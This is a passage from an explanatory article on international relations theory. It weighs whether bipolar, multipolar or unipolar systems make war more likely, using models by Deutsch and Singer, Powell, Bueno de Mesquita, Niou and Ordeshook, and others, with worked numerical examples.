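| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

In the proportional case, each state has N−1 rivals and gives each of them 1/(N−1) of its attention. The divided attention offsets the extra rivals, so the risk to each state stays at 1 however many powers there are. Adding powers still means more wars in the system, because more states face that same risk.

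The total risk of war falls only if the risk in each pair of powers drops much faster than the attention each power gives each rival. Going from two powers to three halves the attention but creates three pairs, so the risk in each pair must fall to less than a third. With five powers, attention falls to a quarter and the risk in each pair must fall to less than a tenth. This is possible, because preparing for war against a particular country takes years of planning, specially designed weapons and a hostile public, and half the effort may produce much less than half the danger. But Deutsch and Singer don't measure how quickly risk falls.

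Their own assumption of a minimum share can also produce the result, though in an odd way. Suppose two states can fight only if each gives the other at least 30% of its attention. If states divide their attention evenly, each rival gets 50% with three powers and 33% with four, so every pair can still fight, and there are more pairs than before. With five powers the share drops to 25% and war becomes impossible. If risk is otherwise proportional to attention, total risk rises from 1 with two powers to 2 with four, then falls to zero with five. A minimum above 50% would make a world of three powers peaceful. Whether a third power makes war more or less likely therefore depends, in this argument, on a number that nobody has measured.

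Equal shares are also unrealistic, because governments pay most attention to the rival that worries them most. Suppose two of five powers each give the other 70% of their attention and split the rest evenly, and the other three divide theirs equally. If the risk in a pair is the average of the two squared shares, the total risk is about 0.9, compared with 0.625 under equal division and 1 in a world of two powers. In this example, one intense rivalry removes most of the benefit of having five powers. The presence of other great powers did not prevent the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914.

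Waltz thinks dividing attention among several powers is dangerous because governments need it to avoid mistakes as well as to prepare for war. If Mearsheimer is right that the superpowers became safer as they learned each other's limits, some of their attention to each other helped keep the peace. Deutsch and Singer's model would need to distinguish this attention from hostile attention.

### What happens in the long run

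Deutsch and Singer concluded that even multipolar systems run on balance-of-power principles eventually destroy themselves, although they judged tight bipolar systems much less stable in both the short and the long run. They cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's account of Renaissance Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. The average loss was a little under 1% a year, which is hardly noticeable in one ruler's lifetime.

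Conquered states seldom return, so a system can shrink even if its members usually protect one another. On this theory, the danger grows as the system shrinks, because each loss leaves fewer partners for the next coalition and lets the remaining states pay more attention to each rival. But new powers can also rise, as Germany, Japan and the United States did in the nineteenth century, and the number of countries has grown greatly since then. The Italian case shows only that a multipolar system can destroy itself.

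Boulding suggests that the number of powers also changes because states, like firms, grow until they become too large to manage, and better communications let a government run a larger state. Two giants may therefore replace several medium-sized powers, much as a competitive market can end up with two sellers. If so, the same changes in technology may alter both the number of great powers and the way they fight, making it harder to tell which of the two affects the frequency of war.

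Deutsch and Singer hoped that a move from the bipolarity of the early 1950s to a more multipolar world in the 1960s might at least give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for order, provided that the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled. In a footnote, they also excluded the effects of radical changes in weapons, including a build-up of weapons of mass destruction to very high levels. Both conditions matter today. By the nuclear standard that Motin and Mearsheimer apply to great powers, a state such as Japan or Germany could become a pole only by acquiring the weapons whose spread Deutsch and Singer wanted to prevent.

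### More conflicts with less at stake

Richard Rosecrance, another American political scientist, thought each side had described only some of the effects. In *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future* (1966), he proposed a system that mixed bipolarity and multipolarity. Haas (1970) summarises Rosecrance's lists of drawbacks and benefits in *International Subsystems*.

| | Two great powers | Several great powers |
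|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | No region is peripheral, and everything becomes political | Less preoccupation with any one rival |
| **Conflict** | Many crises, brinkmanship and spirals of hostility | More conflicts, with outcomes that are harder to predict |
| **Arms** | Two powers strongly motivated to expand their domains | Fewer arms races |
| **Changes in power** | Either significant or trivial | Unclear effects on the overall balance |

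Under bipolarity, no region is peripheral to the superpowers' rivalry. Waltz considers this an advantage, but Rosecrance considers it a disadvantage because it turns local quarrels into tests of strength between the superpowers. He expects war to be more frequent but less severe with several powers than with two, whereas Deutsch and Singer expect it to be both rarer and less intense. Rosecrance also thought that détente, a relaxation of tension between the two sides, was impossible under bipolarity, but the superpowers achieved it within a decade.

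The severity of wars matters at least as much as their frequency, since many small wars could kill far fewer people than a single world war. But both world wars began among several great powers, which is a problem for Rosecrance's argument.

Chain-ganging can make wars among several powers larger, and Wayman describes it in ancient Greece as well as in 1914. Athens could not let Corinth capture the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta could not risk losing Corinth, so a dispute between two lesser cities drew in both alliances. Wayman counts that system as multipolar because Athens and Sparta both depended on allies. If he is right, the case does not support Copeland's view that bipolarity is dangerous. Rosecrance's prediction is plausible when small conflicts stay separate, but much less so when alliances connect them.

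The Stimson Center makes a similar claim about the present. It accepts that multipolar periods have more wars but argues that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. It also warns that the United States could raise the risk of a direct clash by building a bloc against China. That warning fits the argument about cross-cutting ties, since a bloc reduces the number of issues on which its members can work with the other side. The claim about small wars is harder to accept as a general rule, given the two world wars.

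Rosecrance's preferred "bi-multipolar" system was meant to combine the control that two superpowers provide with the divided attention that several powers provide. These benefits partly conflict, because two superpowers keep control of events by watching each other closely, and the more closely they watch, the less the other powers distract them from their rivalry. As a rough illustration, total risk in the example of five powers with one intense rivalry was only about a tenth lower than in a world of two powers. A mixed system could still be safer if the other powers mediate between the superpowers or refuse to join their blocs.

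## The case that the distribution of power matters more than the number of powers

Some scholars think the risk of war depends more on how unequal the great powers are than on how many there are, which is the question that divides Waltz and his opponents. Five great powers can be nearly equal, or one can be far ahead of the other four, and the risk of war may differ more between these two cases than between a world of five powers and a world of two. Mearsheimer moved towards this view when he separated balanced from unbalanced multipolarity. He thought that a power far ahead of its neighbours made war more likely, whereas a rival school thinks such a power keeps the peace.

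### One state far ahead

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that peace is safest under a preponderance of power, when one side is much stronger than any challenger. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) quotes his reasoning that a much stronger state can get its way without a war and that its weaker opponent has nothing to gain by starting one. In his power transition theory, the danger of war is greatest when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up with the state that leads it.

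*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) traces the idea to Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In this theory, a stable system has a clear ranking of states, with an unchallenged dominant power at the top. When a lower-ranked state grows much faster than the leader, the division of territory and prestige no longer matches the states' strength. Other states ally with one rival or the other, and each side comes to see the other's gain as its own loss. A small incident can then set off a hegemonic war, which draws in nearly every state and decides which of them will lead.

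Sparta led Greece while power depended on farming and land armies. After the Persian wars, ships, trade and money came to matter more, and new walls protected Athens from the Spartan army. Athens adapted, but Sparta's economy ran on slave labour, and its rulers feared that outside influence would start a revolt. They went to war when they thought Athens might gain control of Megara, a city from which the Athenians could have reached the Peloponnese and helped the slaves to rebel. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then, but the Spartans believed time was against them, and Gilpin thinks this belief mattered more than the actual balance of power.

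Scholars have fitted the Peloponnesian War to three different theories, so it can't be used to choose between them. Copeland treats it as a war between two poles, started by the declining one. Wayman calls the system multipolar because both Athens and Sparta depended on allies. Gilpin sees the war as the breakdown of a hierarchy with one state at the top.

Gilpin counts three hegemonic wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. He accepts that most wars have nothing to do with the ranking of states and grow out of ordinary distrust, so a system with a secure leader could still have many of them. He also concedes that his theory cannot predict when a hegemonic war will come, who will start it or who will benefit. He starts from great wars and looks back for a shift in power, but a fair test would also have to count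 shifts that happened without war, such as the United States overtaking Britain around the end of the nineteenth century.

### Wars of a single great power

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, applied the idea of preponderance to the period after the Cold War and argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would fight it for leadership. The United States could also protect other important states, which would then have less reason to arm against one another, and it could settle their quarrels by taking a side. He thought the main threat to this arrangement was American withdrawal from world affairs.

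In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one of them, but he looks at wars between that power and weaker states. When there are two or more great powers, a weak state that fears one of them can look to another for protection. Under unipolarity there is no other great power to protect it. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A weak state that distrusts the dominant power therefore has to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the dominant power has a reason to attack before it finishes, even if the dominant power only wants to keep things as they are.

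The kind of war depends on what the dominant power does. If it defends the existing order or tries to change it in its own favour, Monteiro expects it to fight weak states that resist. If it withdraws, he expects wars among other states, including nuclear-armed ones. He notes that India and Pakistan fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, while the United States was busy in Kosovo. The timing is weak evidence, because Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

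Monteiro supports his case with a count of wars between states since 1816. The last row of the table restates his figures by calendar year.

| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–89, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average number of great powers** | 6.1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Share of great-power years at war** | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| **Wars involving a great power** | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| **Such wars per 100 great-power years** | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
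| **Such wars per 100 calendar years** | 25 | 7 | 18 |

A great-power year is one year for one great power, so a world with six great powers has six of them every calendar year. Monteiro describes 4.2% and 18.2% as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out in any given year, but they are rates per great-power year. Counted by calendar year, such wars began more often in the multipolar period than in the unipolar one. His figures show that the United States fought a lot while it was the only great power, but not that the system as a whole had more wars.

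The two later columns also contain only seven wars in total. Monteiro counts only the superpowers as great powers after 1945, which leaves out the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956. He does not present the figures as a test of his theory because he considers the unipolar period too short for one.

Wohlforth (2012) granted in a review that Monteiro had found two gaps in his argument: it overlooked that peace among the leading states depends on the United States choosing to protect them, as well as on its strength, and it left out wars that involve weak states. But he called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying Iraq and Afghanistan. Both wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, fought alongside recognised governments, and he attributes well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990 to those campaigns. A theory about weak states without patrons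 does not readily explain those campaigns. He ranked the years since 1990 as the most peaceful since the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, military spending as a share of the economy, or a person's chance of dying in organised violence.

That record is real, but it supports unipolarity only about as well as the peace of 1945–90 supports bipolarity, because nuclear weapons were present throughout both periods. Wohlforth was also writing ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the United States was still the only pole in 2023, that invasion is a major war under unipolarity. The 1999 argument, as quoted by Monteiro, says the theory applies with less force when a second-rank power threatens a weaker state that has no close ties to the leader. The invasion fits this exception, so it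 doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that the exception allows for a very large war.

### Cautious leaders and bold ones

Waltz expects uncertainty about coalitions to cause mistakes, while Morgenthau expects it to make leaders careful. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another American political scientist, objected that such arguments assume leaders generally share one attitude to risk. In *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978), he instead assumed that attitudes vary, with most leaders near the middle and a few very cautious or very bold. More powers might still mean more uncertainty, but some leaders would respond with restraint and others with force, so no general law would link the number of powers to war.

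Bueno de Mesquita's wider theory uses expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *An Expected Utility Theory of International Conflict* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1980) sets out the theory's basic rule, that states start wars only if they expect to gain from them.

A small example shows how attitudes to risk change the decision to go to war. Suppose a leader holds 50 of 100 units in peacetime and would hold 55 on average after a war, including its costs. If everyone knows what a third power will do, the result is 55 for certain. If nobody knows, the result is equally likely to be 100 or 10, which also averages 55.

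A risk-neutral leader cares only about the average outcome, so they attack whether or not they know the line-up. A cautious leader might value each outcome at its square root, so that going from 0 to 10 units matters more than going from 90 to 100. Peace, at 50 units, is then worth √50, or 7.1. If the line-up is known, attacking brings a certain 55 units, worth 7.4, so the cautious leader attacks. If the line-up is uncertain, attacking brings an even chance of 100 or 10 units, worth (10 + 3.2)/2, or 6.6, so the cautious leader stays at peace.

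Now suppose that war is worth 45 on average, either for certain or as an even chance of 90 or 0. A bold leader, who values each outcome at its square, values peace (worth 50) at 2,500 and a certain 45 at 2,025, and so chooses peace. The same leader values the gamble at 4,050 and chooses war because the outcome is uncertain.

| Leader | War brings 55 for certain | War brings 100 or 10 | War brings 45 for certain | War brings 90 or 0 |
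|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | Attacks | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |
| **Neutral** | Attacks | Attacks | Holds back | Holds back |
| **Bold** | Attacks | Attacks | Holds back | Attacks |

If cautious and bold leaders are equally common, and both situations come up equally often, uncertainty doesn't change the attack rate. The war rate can still rise with the number of powers, because one bold leader is enough to start a war. If one leader in ten is bold, the chance that at least one great power has a bold leader is 19% with two powers and 41% with five. Variation in leaders' attitudes therefore undermines a general law about how each state behaves, but having more possible attackers can still make war more likely.

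Bueno de Mesquita also assumed that uncertainty comes from changes in the system's structure, whatever that structure is. Five powers with settled relations may understand one another better than two powers whose rivalry has just begun. This agrees with Mearsheimer's point that the superpowers needed time to learn each other's limits, though he used it to argue for bipolarity.

Some later work still assumes that leaders share the same attitude to risk. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises a theory in which several roughly equal powers create the greatest uncertainty, because any strong outsider could change the course of a war. The theory predicts fewer conflicts because it assumes that leaders respond to uncertainty with prudence, so it covers only the cautious row of the table, not the bold one. Scarborough (1988), in *Polarity, Power, and Risk in International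 Disputes*, follows Bueno de Mesquita more closely. In her model, the number of powers and the strength of the two opponents affect how a dispute ends, but how much each matters depends on the leader's attitude to risk.

Bueno de Mesquita's theory has met serious criticism. His 1981 book, *The War Trap*, reported an impressive statistical test of it. *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984) argues that the theory does not follow from the book's assumptions, and that the version he tested looks more like a rival theory he claimed to have discredited. Attitudes to risk are also hard to observe, and explaining a war by leaders' boldness is circular unless there is evidence of that boldness besides their decision to fight. These objections do not affect the point about Waltz and Morgenthau, which depends only on the arithmetic above.

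### Bargaining over what power can take

The example leaves out the other side's choices. If a war would leave the attacker with 55 units, the defender would do better to hand over five units than to fight, because in a war it would lose at least five and also bear its own costs. Powell built a model of two states to find out when they would reach such a deal and when they would fight.

When one state grows stronger, a weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand from it, which is Organski's point. But the stronger state will also demand more, and the weaker state may resist the larger demand, which is why defenders of a balance of power think equality restrains everyone. Verbal argument cannot settle which effect is larger.

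In the model, states A and B share a territory. A holds a share q of it and would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. So p describes the distribution of power and q the distribution of benefits. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, whoever wins. The two states take turns proposing a new division. Each can accept the other's proposal, reject it and make a new one, or attack. The simplest version assumes both states are neutral towards risk.

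At most one of the two states can be dissatisfied enough to fight. A gets p − a from war on average, so it prefers war to the existing division only if p − a is greater than q. B prefers war only if 1 − p − b is greater than 1 − q. Adding the two conditions gives a + b < 0, which is impossible because both states lose something by fighting.

Next, suppose that A is the dissatisfied state and B knows A's exact cost of fighting, a. B then offers A a share of p − a, which is A's chance of winning minus that cost. A accepts because it would gain nothing more by fighting. If A holds half the territory, has an 80% chance of winning and has a cost of fighting of 0.1, B gives it 70%. War never occurs in this version, however unequal the two states are.

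War becomes possible when B does not know A's cost of fighting. Suppose B knows only that this cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If B offers A a share x, A attacks whenever its cost is below p − x, so the chance of war is p − x. A larger offer makes war less likely, but it gives up territory needlessly if A would have accepted less. Powell proves that a dissatisfied A either accepts B's offer or attacks, and never stalls by making a counter-offer.

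B's best offer leaves a risk of war of (1 − b)/2, where b is B's cost of war, so a state that expects to suffer less in a war accepts a higher risk of one. The risk is never more than p − q, A's chance of winning minus its present share, because A can refuse any smaller share and keep what it has. If A's chance of winning is 80% and its share is 50%, B offers A 60% of the territory and accepts a 20% risk of war when b is 0.6. When b is 0.2, B offers A only its present 50% and accepts a 30% risk.

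Averaging over all the costs that B might have, and writing g for the gap between p and q in either direction, Powell gets:

probability of war = g − g² when g is at most 1/2, and 1/4 when it is larger

| A's chance of winning | A's share of the territory | Gap | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 21% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 25% |

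In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on whether the division of benefits matches the division of power. An even balance of power is safe in the first row but dangerous in the fourth, and a lopsided balance is safe in the second but dangerous in the third. The 25% ceiling comes from the assumption about costs, but the probability of war is zero when power and benefits match for any two states that are neutral or cautious about risk. Powell did not solve the model for bold leaders, who are the most worrying under Bueno de Mesquita's argument.

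Powell notes that his result echoes Gilpin's explanation of hegemonic war as a mismatch between power and benefits. The result also suggests why dominance can look peaceful. A state that has just won a great war can arrange the peace to match its strength, so its power (p) and benefits (q) start close together. If both are 80% and a challenger then catches up until each side is equally likely to win a war, the risk of war rises from zero to 21%, as power transition theory would predict. But if the leader gives up territory at the same pace, the risk stays at zero.

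Other models produce different results because they give the states different choices. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found no relation between dissatisfaction and war in a version where the size of each state's demand is fixed in advance, for instance by domestic politics, so states cannot ask for less to reduce the danger. James Fearon found that the probability of war can be independent of the balance of power in a model where one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other must accept it or fight.

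Powell's formulas help explain Fearon's result. If A cannot keep its present share by refusing an offer, the limit of p − q disappears. B's preferred risk of (1 − b)/2 remains, and it does not depend on p or q, so a stronger A gets a better offer with the same chance of war. Fearon's model suits disputes in which a state seizes territory and dares its rival to respond, while Powell's suits negotiations in which either side can walk away. The effect of the balance of power therefore depends on how a dispute unfolds, even with only two states.

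If Powell is right, statistical studies that compare equal and unequal pairs of states without measuring who is dissatisfied may give misleading answers. He suggests this may be why their results conflict. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether equality or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes.

### When power shifts

Powell holds the balance of power fixed, so his model cannot show what happens while one state overtakes another. Kim and Morrow, who studied this in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), see nothing special about the moment of equality. A rising state that goes from 60% to 70% of its rival's strength can expect better terms, just as when it draws level or pulls ahead. If both sides see the change coming, the declining state should make concessions along the way, so grievances should not build up into a great war.

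Kim and Morrow still expect some wars during such shifts, because the two sides may judge the changing risks of fighting differently. For typical values in their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, if it dislikes the existing arrangement, if it expects small losses from war and if it is growing slowly, since it then gains less by waiting. Copeland argues that the danger comes from a declining state that expects worse terms later. Kim and Morrow's model complicates this argument, because in it the expected change in terms does not by itself give either side a motive for war.

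They argue that a shift in power can directly cause only a small war, because no government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody. The small war becomes a great one if other powers join, as happened after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914 and Germany attacked Poland in 1939. That requires an issue important enough to involve every power, or connected disputes that pull them in one by one. Once several powers are fighting, the sides are often more evenly matched, there are more fronts, allies have to agree on peace terms, and no outsider is left to end the war by threatening to join.

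In this view, the distribution of power affects whether a war starts, and the alliances and disputes among the other powers affect how far it spreads. The claim that governments expect short wars is less certain. Gilpin says Spartan leaders thought that war was coming anyway and that waiting would make it worse. A government that believes this might accept a long war.

### Adding a third state to the bargain

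Powell calls the restriction to two states the most significant limitation of his model. In the model, two powers can be safe or dangerous depending on how they divide the benefits. But it offers little evidence about the effect of adding a third power, because states can combine against an aggressor only when there are at least three of them.

A rough extension of Powell's model shows that the risk of war can depend on which side a third state is expected to join. Suppose that A and B are equally strong and each holds half the territory, so the risk of war between them is zero. A third state of the same strength will join one of them if they fight, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its total strength. If everyone knows that the third state will join A, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds, which is one-sixth more than its share of the territory, and Powell's formula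 gives a 14% chance of war. If A and B both think that the third state is equally likely to join either of them, A's chance of winning remains one-half and the risk of war stays at zero.

In the worst case, A and B are each convinced that the third state will help them. Each then expects to win two-thirds of the territory on average, before subtracting losses from the war. No division can satisfy both unless they expect their combined losses to be worth at least a third of the territory. Powell rules this case out by assuming that the two sides agree on the chance of winning, but Waltz thinks great powers are likely to make this kind of mistake when there are several of them.

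## Whether third parties deter attack or invite it

A third state can protect a weak one by threatening to turn on whoever attacks it. It can also join the attacker and share the spoils, as the Soviet Union did in Poland in 1939. Defenders of multipolarity rely on the first possibility, and their critics warn of the second. Game models help show when each is likely, which depends largely on whether the two attackers could trust each other after winning.

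### The three-person duel

The simplest model is a duel among three people, sometimes called a truel. Suppose A always hits, B hits two times in three and C hits one time in three. They take turns firing, in the order C, B, A, until one is left. Each wants only to be the last survivor.

C's best first move is to miss on purpose. B then fires at A, because A will otherwise kill B on the next turn. If B hits, C shoots first in a duel with B and has a 3/7 chance of winning. If B misses, A shoots B, the more dangerous opponent, and C gets one shot at A. C's chance of surviving is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 25/63. B's is 24/63, and A's is 14/63.

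C does worse by trying to hit someone. If C kills A, B has the next shot at C. If C kills B, A kills C for certain.

| C's first shot | C's chance if the shot hits | C's chance if it misses | C's chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At A** | 14% | 40% | 31% |
| **At B** | 0% | 40% | 26% |
| **Misses on purpose** | – | 40% | 40% |

If C fought A alone and shot first, C would survive 33% of the time and A 67%. Adding B raises C's chance to 40% and cuts A's to 22%. Here the third player protects the weakest player and harms the strongest. But Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives the conditions under which the weakest player should fire at the strongest instead of deliberately missing.

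C's advantage doesn't depend on firing first. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, by Amengual and Toral, also analyzes a version where chance decides who fires next, and A, B and C hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. Each player's best strategy is to aim at the stronger of the other two, and A wins 29% of the time, B 35% and C 36%.

But A and B could both do better by killing C first. The table uses Amengual and Toral's figures for the case where C aims at A, and lists A's chance of winning first, then B's.

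| | B aims at C | B aims at A |
|---|---|---|
| **A aims at C** | 43%, 48% | 24%, 54% |
| **A aims at B** | 48%, 29% | 29%, 35% |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the two strong players. Both gain if they agree to fire at C first, but each gains more by breaking the agreement and firing at the other. If they could enforce the agreement, C's chance of winning would fall from 36% to about 8%. C's weakness protects it only because A and B cannot trust each other, and Amengual and Toral's version of the game does not allow pacts.

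When Amengual and Toral give players random hit rates and choose the firing order at random, the best shots still win most often, so weakness is not an advantage in general. C does well in the examples because both opponents are much better shots and so have more to fear from each other than from C.

The three-player duel also leaves out important features of war. Two of the three players die in every game, so it predicts who will be attacked but not how often attacks occur. If the players wanted only to survive, all three could keep missing on purpose for ever, but two players could do the same. A player also gains no strength by killing an opponent, whereas a state that conquers another often gains people, land and industry to use in the next war.

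### Sparing a state that may be needed later

Political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a game in 1986 in which conquest makes states stronger. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed it in their 1989 book, *The Balance of Power*. States hold shares of a fixed total of resources, which they value for their own sake and also use to fight. Any state or coalition with more than half of the total can defeat all the others and take their resources. No authority enforces agreements, so partners can turn on each other after a victory.

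Suppose state A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. Any two of them hold more than half of the 300 units, so they can defeat the third. A and B threaten to attack C and share its 80 units. If they split them equally, A will have 160 and B 140, and A can then conquer B. If B gets more than 50 of the 80, B will have more than half of the total and can conquer A. The only division that is safe for both gives 30 units to A and 50 to B, which leaves each with 150.

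C can therefore save itself by giving A 30 units without a fight. A accepts, since B would never knowingly let it take more. A now has 150 units, exactly as many as B, with 100, and C, with 50, have combined. B also has a reason not to attack C, because C could respond by surrendering its remaining resources to A, making A strong enough to conquer B.

| State under threat | Cheapest way to safety | A, B and C afterwards |
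|---|---|---|
| **A (120)** | Gives 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |
| **B (100)** | Gives 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| **C (80)** | Gives 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |

In this example the strongest state has to give up the most to be safe, because its rivals are further from having half of the total. Whichever state is threatened, all three survive and none has to fight.

Boulding asked what makes a state essential. In the model, a state is essential if it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If four states have resources of 120, 100, 70 and 10, the smallest never makes that difference, so the others lose no useful partner by dividing it among themselves. Eighteenth-century Poland may have been in this position, but knowing that a state disappeared makes it too easy to conclude that nobody needed it.

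*Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that a system in these models is stable when every state can guarantee its own survival. Ordeshook and his co-authors distinguish this from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. In the example, C's position is stable only in the first sense, because C stays independent but gives up more than a third of its resources under threat.

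The argument also assumes that states can measure power very precisely. If A's forces turn out to be 5% stronger than everyone believed, C's concession has given A enough to conquer both of the others. Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions to Germany in 1938, and Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later. Czechoslovakia was not a great power and had little choice, but the case shows how a concession can fail when it doesn't leave the stronger state facing an equal coalition. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) claim only that there is "at least one world, albeit abstract" in which a balance of power secures every state's sovereignty.

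Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reaches a similar conclusion without letting states give up resources in exchange for safety. When two states attack a third, the victim resists one of them and the other absorbs its resources unopposed. The attacker facing resistance cannot let the unopposed one gain more than half of all resources, so it has to change sides before the victim is eliminated. How much the victim keeps depends on how fast the unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long the other takes to redirect its forces. Wagner suggests that the US-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany may be a real example.

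Which of the two routes to survival is open to C depends on timing. Wagner notes that C's gift to A works only if B cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If B can make a counter-offer, B and C will both prefer to join forces against A when A tries to take the gift, so the gift cannot protect C. C then depends on one attacker changing sides, and it loses more resources that way than it would have given to A.

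Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. Motin ranks systems of three powers as the most warlike. Both findings can be right because Wagner measures whether states survive, while Motin measures how often they fight. Three states that keep changing sides to save one another may fight often. Wagner also finds that each type of system has at least one distribution of power that brings peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these distributions are unequal.

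Wagner concludes that states may be less secure if they become better at making binding agreements. In the duel, A and B can safely destroy C if each can guarantee not to attack the other afterwards. States' inability to make binding promises, which people usually regard as a cause of war, therefore protects the intended victim when such promises would hold an aggressive coalition together.

A sudden collapse removes some of this protection. Motin expects that the two weaker powers in a three-power system will usually ally against the strongest, but that if any one power abruptly declines, the other two will race to prey on it. Suppose the powers have 110, 100 and 80 units, and a civil war cuts the weakest to 20. The total is now 230, so whichever rival seizes those 20 units will hold more than half. The declining state could in theory save itself by giving the strongest power 5 units, which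 would bring the strongest to exactly half, but a state in a civil war may have no government able to make that offer in time.

### When joining the attacker pays

Much of this reasoning assumes that states eventually oppose any state that is about to become dominant. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, observes that scholars have traditionally accepted this, whereas statesmen have often believed that states join the winning side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. A great power can safely ignore a distant loss if other states will resist the conqueror, but if they bandwagon, one conquest leads to the next, and even places of little value may be worth defending.

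*In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) extends the study of bargaining to three states, in which one can attack another and the third can join the attacker, join the victim or stand aside. Powell found no general tendency to balance, and joining the attacker is often the third state's best choice. Doing so can raise its chance of winning, but may leave it sharing the spoils with a dangerous partner.

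A rough example, much simpler than Powell's model, shows how the two considerations compete. A has 120 units and attacks C, which has 80, while B has 100. The winning side takes everything the losers have, and partners divide it in proportion to their strength. If the chance of victory is also proportional to strength, B ends up with 100 units on average whatever it does, so its choice depends on the costs of fighting.

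Large forces may have an advantage more than proportional to their size, because they can surround or overwhelm small ones. Suppose the odds depend on the square of each side's strength, so that a side twice as strong wins 80% of the time instead of two-thirds. B's choice then matters a great deal. The table shows how many units B can expect, before subtracting the costs of war.

| B's choice | If the survivors then keep the peace | If they fight until one is left |
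|---|---|---|
| **Joins A, the attacker** | 120 | 109 |
| **Joins C, the victim** | 115 | 127 |
| **Stands aside** | 100 | 60 |

If the winners will leave each other alone, B should join the attacker, A, because that side is more likely to win. If the winners will fight each other afterwards, B should join C, because C will be easier to defeat later. This supports Wagner's point about agreements, since whether B helps to divide C or protects it depends on whether B trusts A.

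Distrust does not always save the victim, though. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power. Two of them may combine against the third, even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards, because the result of each fight is a matter of chance. In Niou and Ordeshook's game, the larger side always wins, so a partner that would be left with 140 units against 160 refuses to take part. If the larger side only has better odds, the same partner has nearly an even chance of winning everything and may accept the risk.

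This is a serious problem for the argument that third states reliably protect victims. The outcomes of real wars are uncertain, and leaders who start them often overestimate their chances. The logic of Niou and Ordeshook's game probably applies best when everyone agrees on who would win.

Third states also have reasons to do nothing. In *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, Savic and Shirkey argue that states balance only because of a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to the expense of arming and making alliances but can't trust each other to keep it. A potential balancer must weigh that certain expense now against uncertain harm later. They conclude that states are more likely to delay balancing than to leave it to another state, and that doubts about a rising state's capabilities cause more trouble than doubts about its intentions.

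Buck-passing should be more common when there are more great powers, because a state can pass the buck only if another state might take it. Delay requires only one hesitant protector, so if Savic and Shirkey are right, the slow response to Germany in the 1930s is weaker evidence against multipolarity than Waltz and Mearsheimer suppose. But the two motives are hard to tell apart, because a government that is waiting for more information may also be hoping that another state will act.

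### Networks of alliances

In the models above, any two states can join forces immediately. Real states usually need an existing relationship to plan a war together, and a state's allies are often not allied with one another. Jackson and Nei (2014) ask in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* whether any pattern of alliances could keep the peace under these conditions.

In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is greater than the defenders' strength multiplied by a number γ (gamma), which measures the advantage of defence. If γ is 1, the stronger side wins, and if γ is 2, attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength. A network is "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

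- No country is open to a successful attack.
- No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance.
- No country could drop an ally and still be safe.

Jackson and Nei assume that every alliance is at least a slight burden, so countries drop the ones they don't need. They also assume that a conqueror gains more than it loses.

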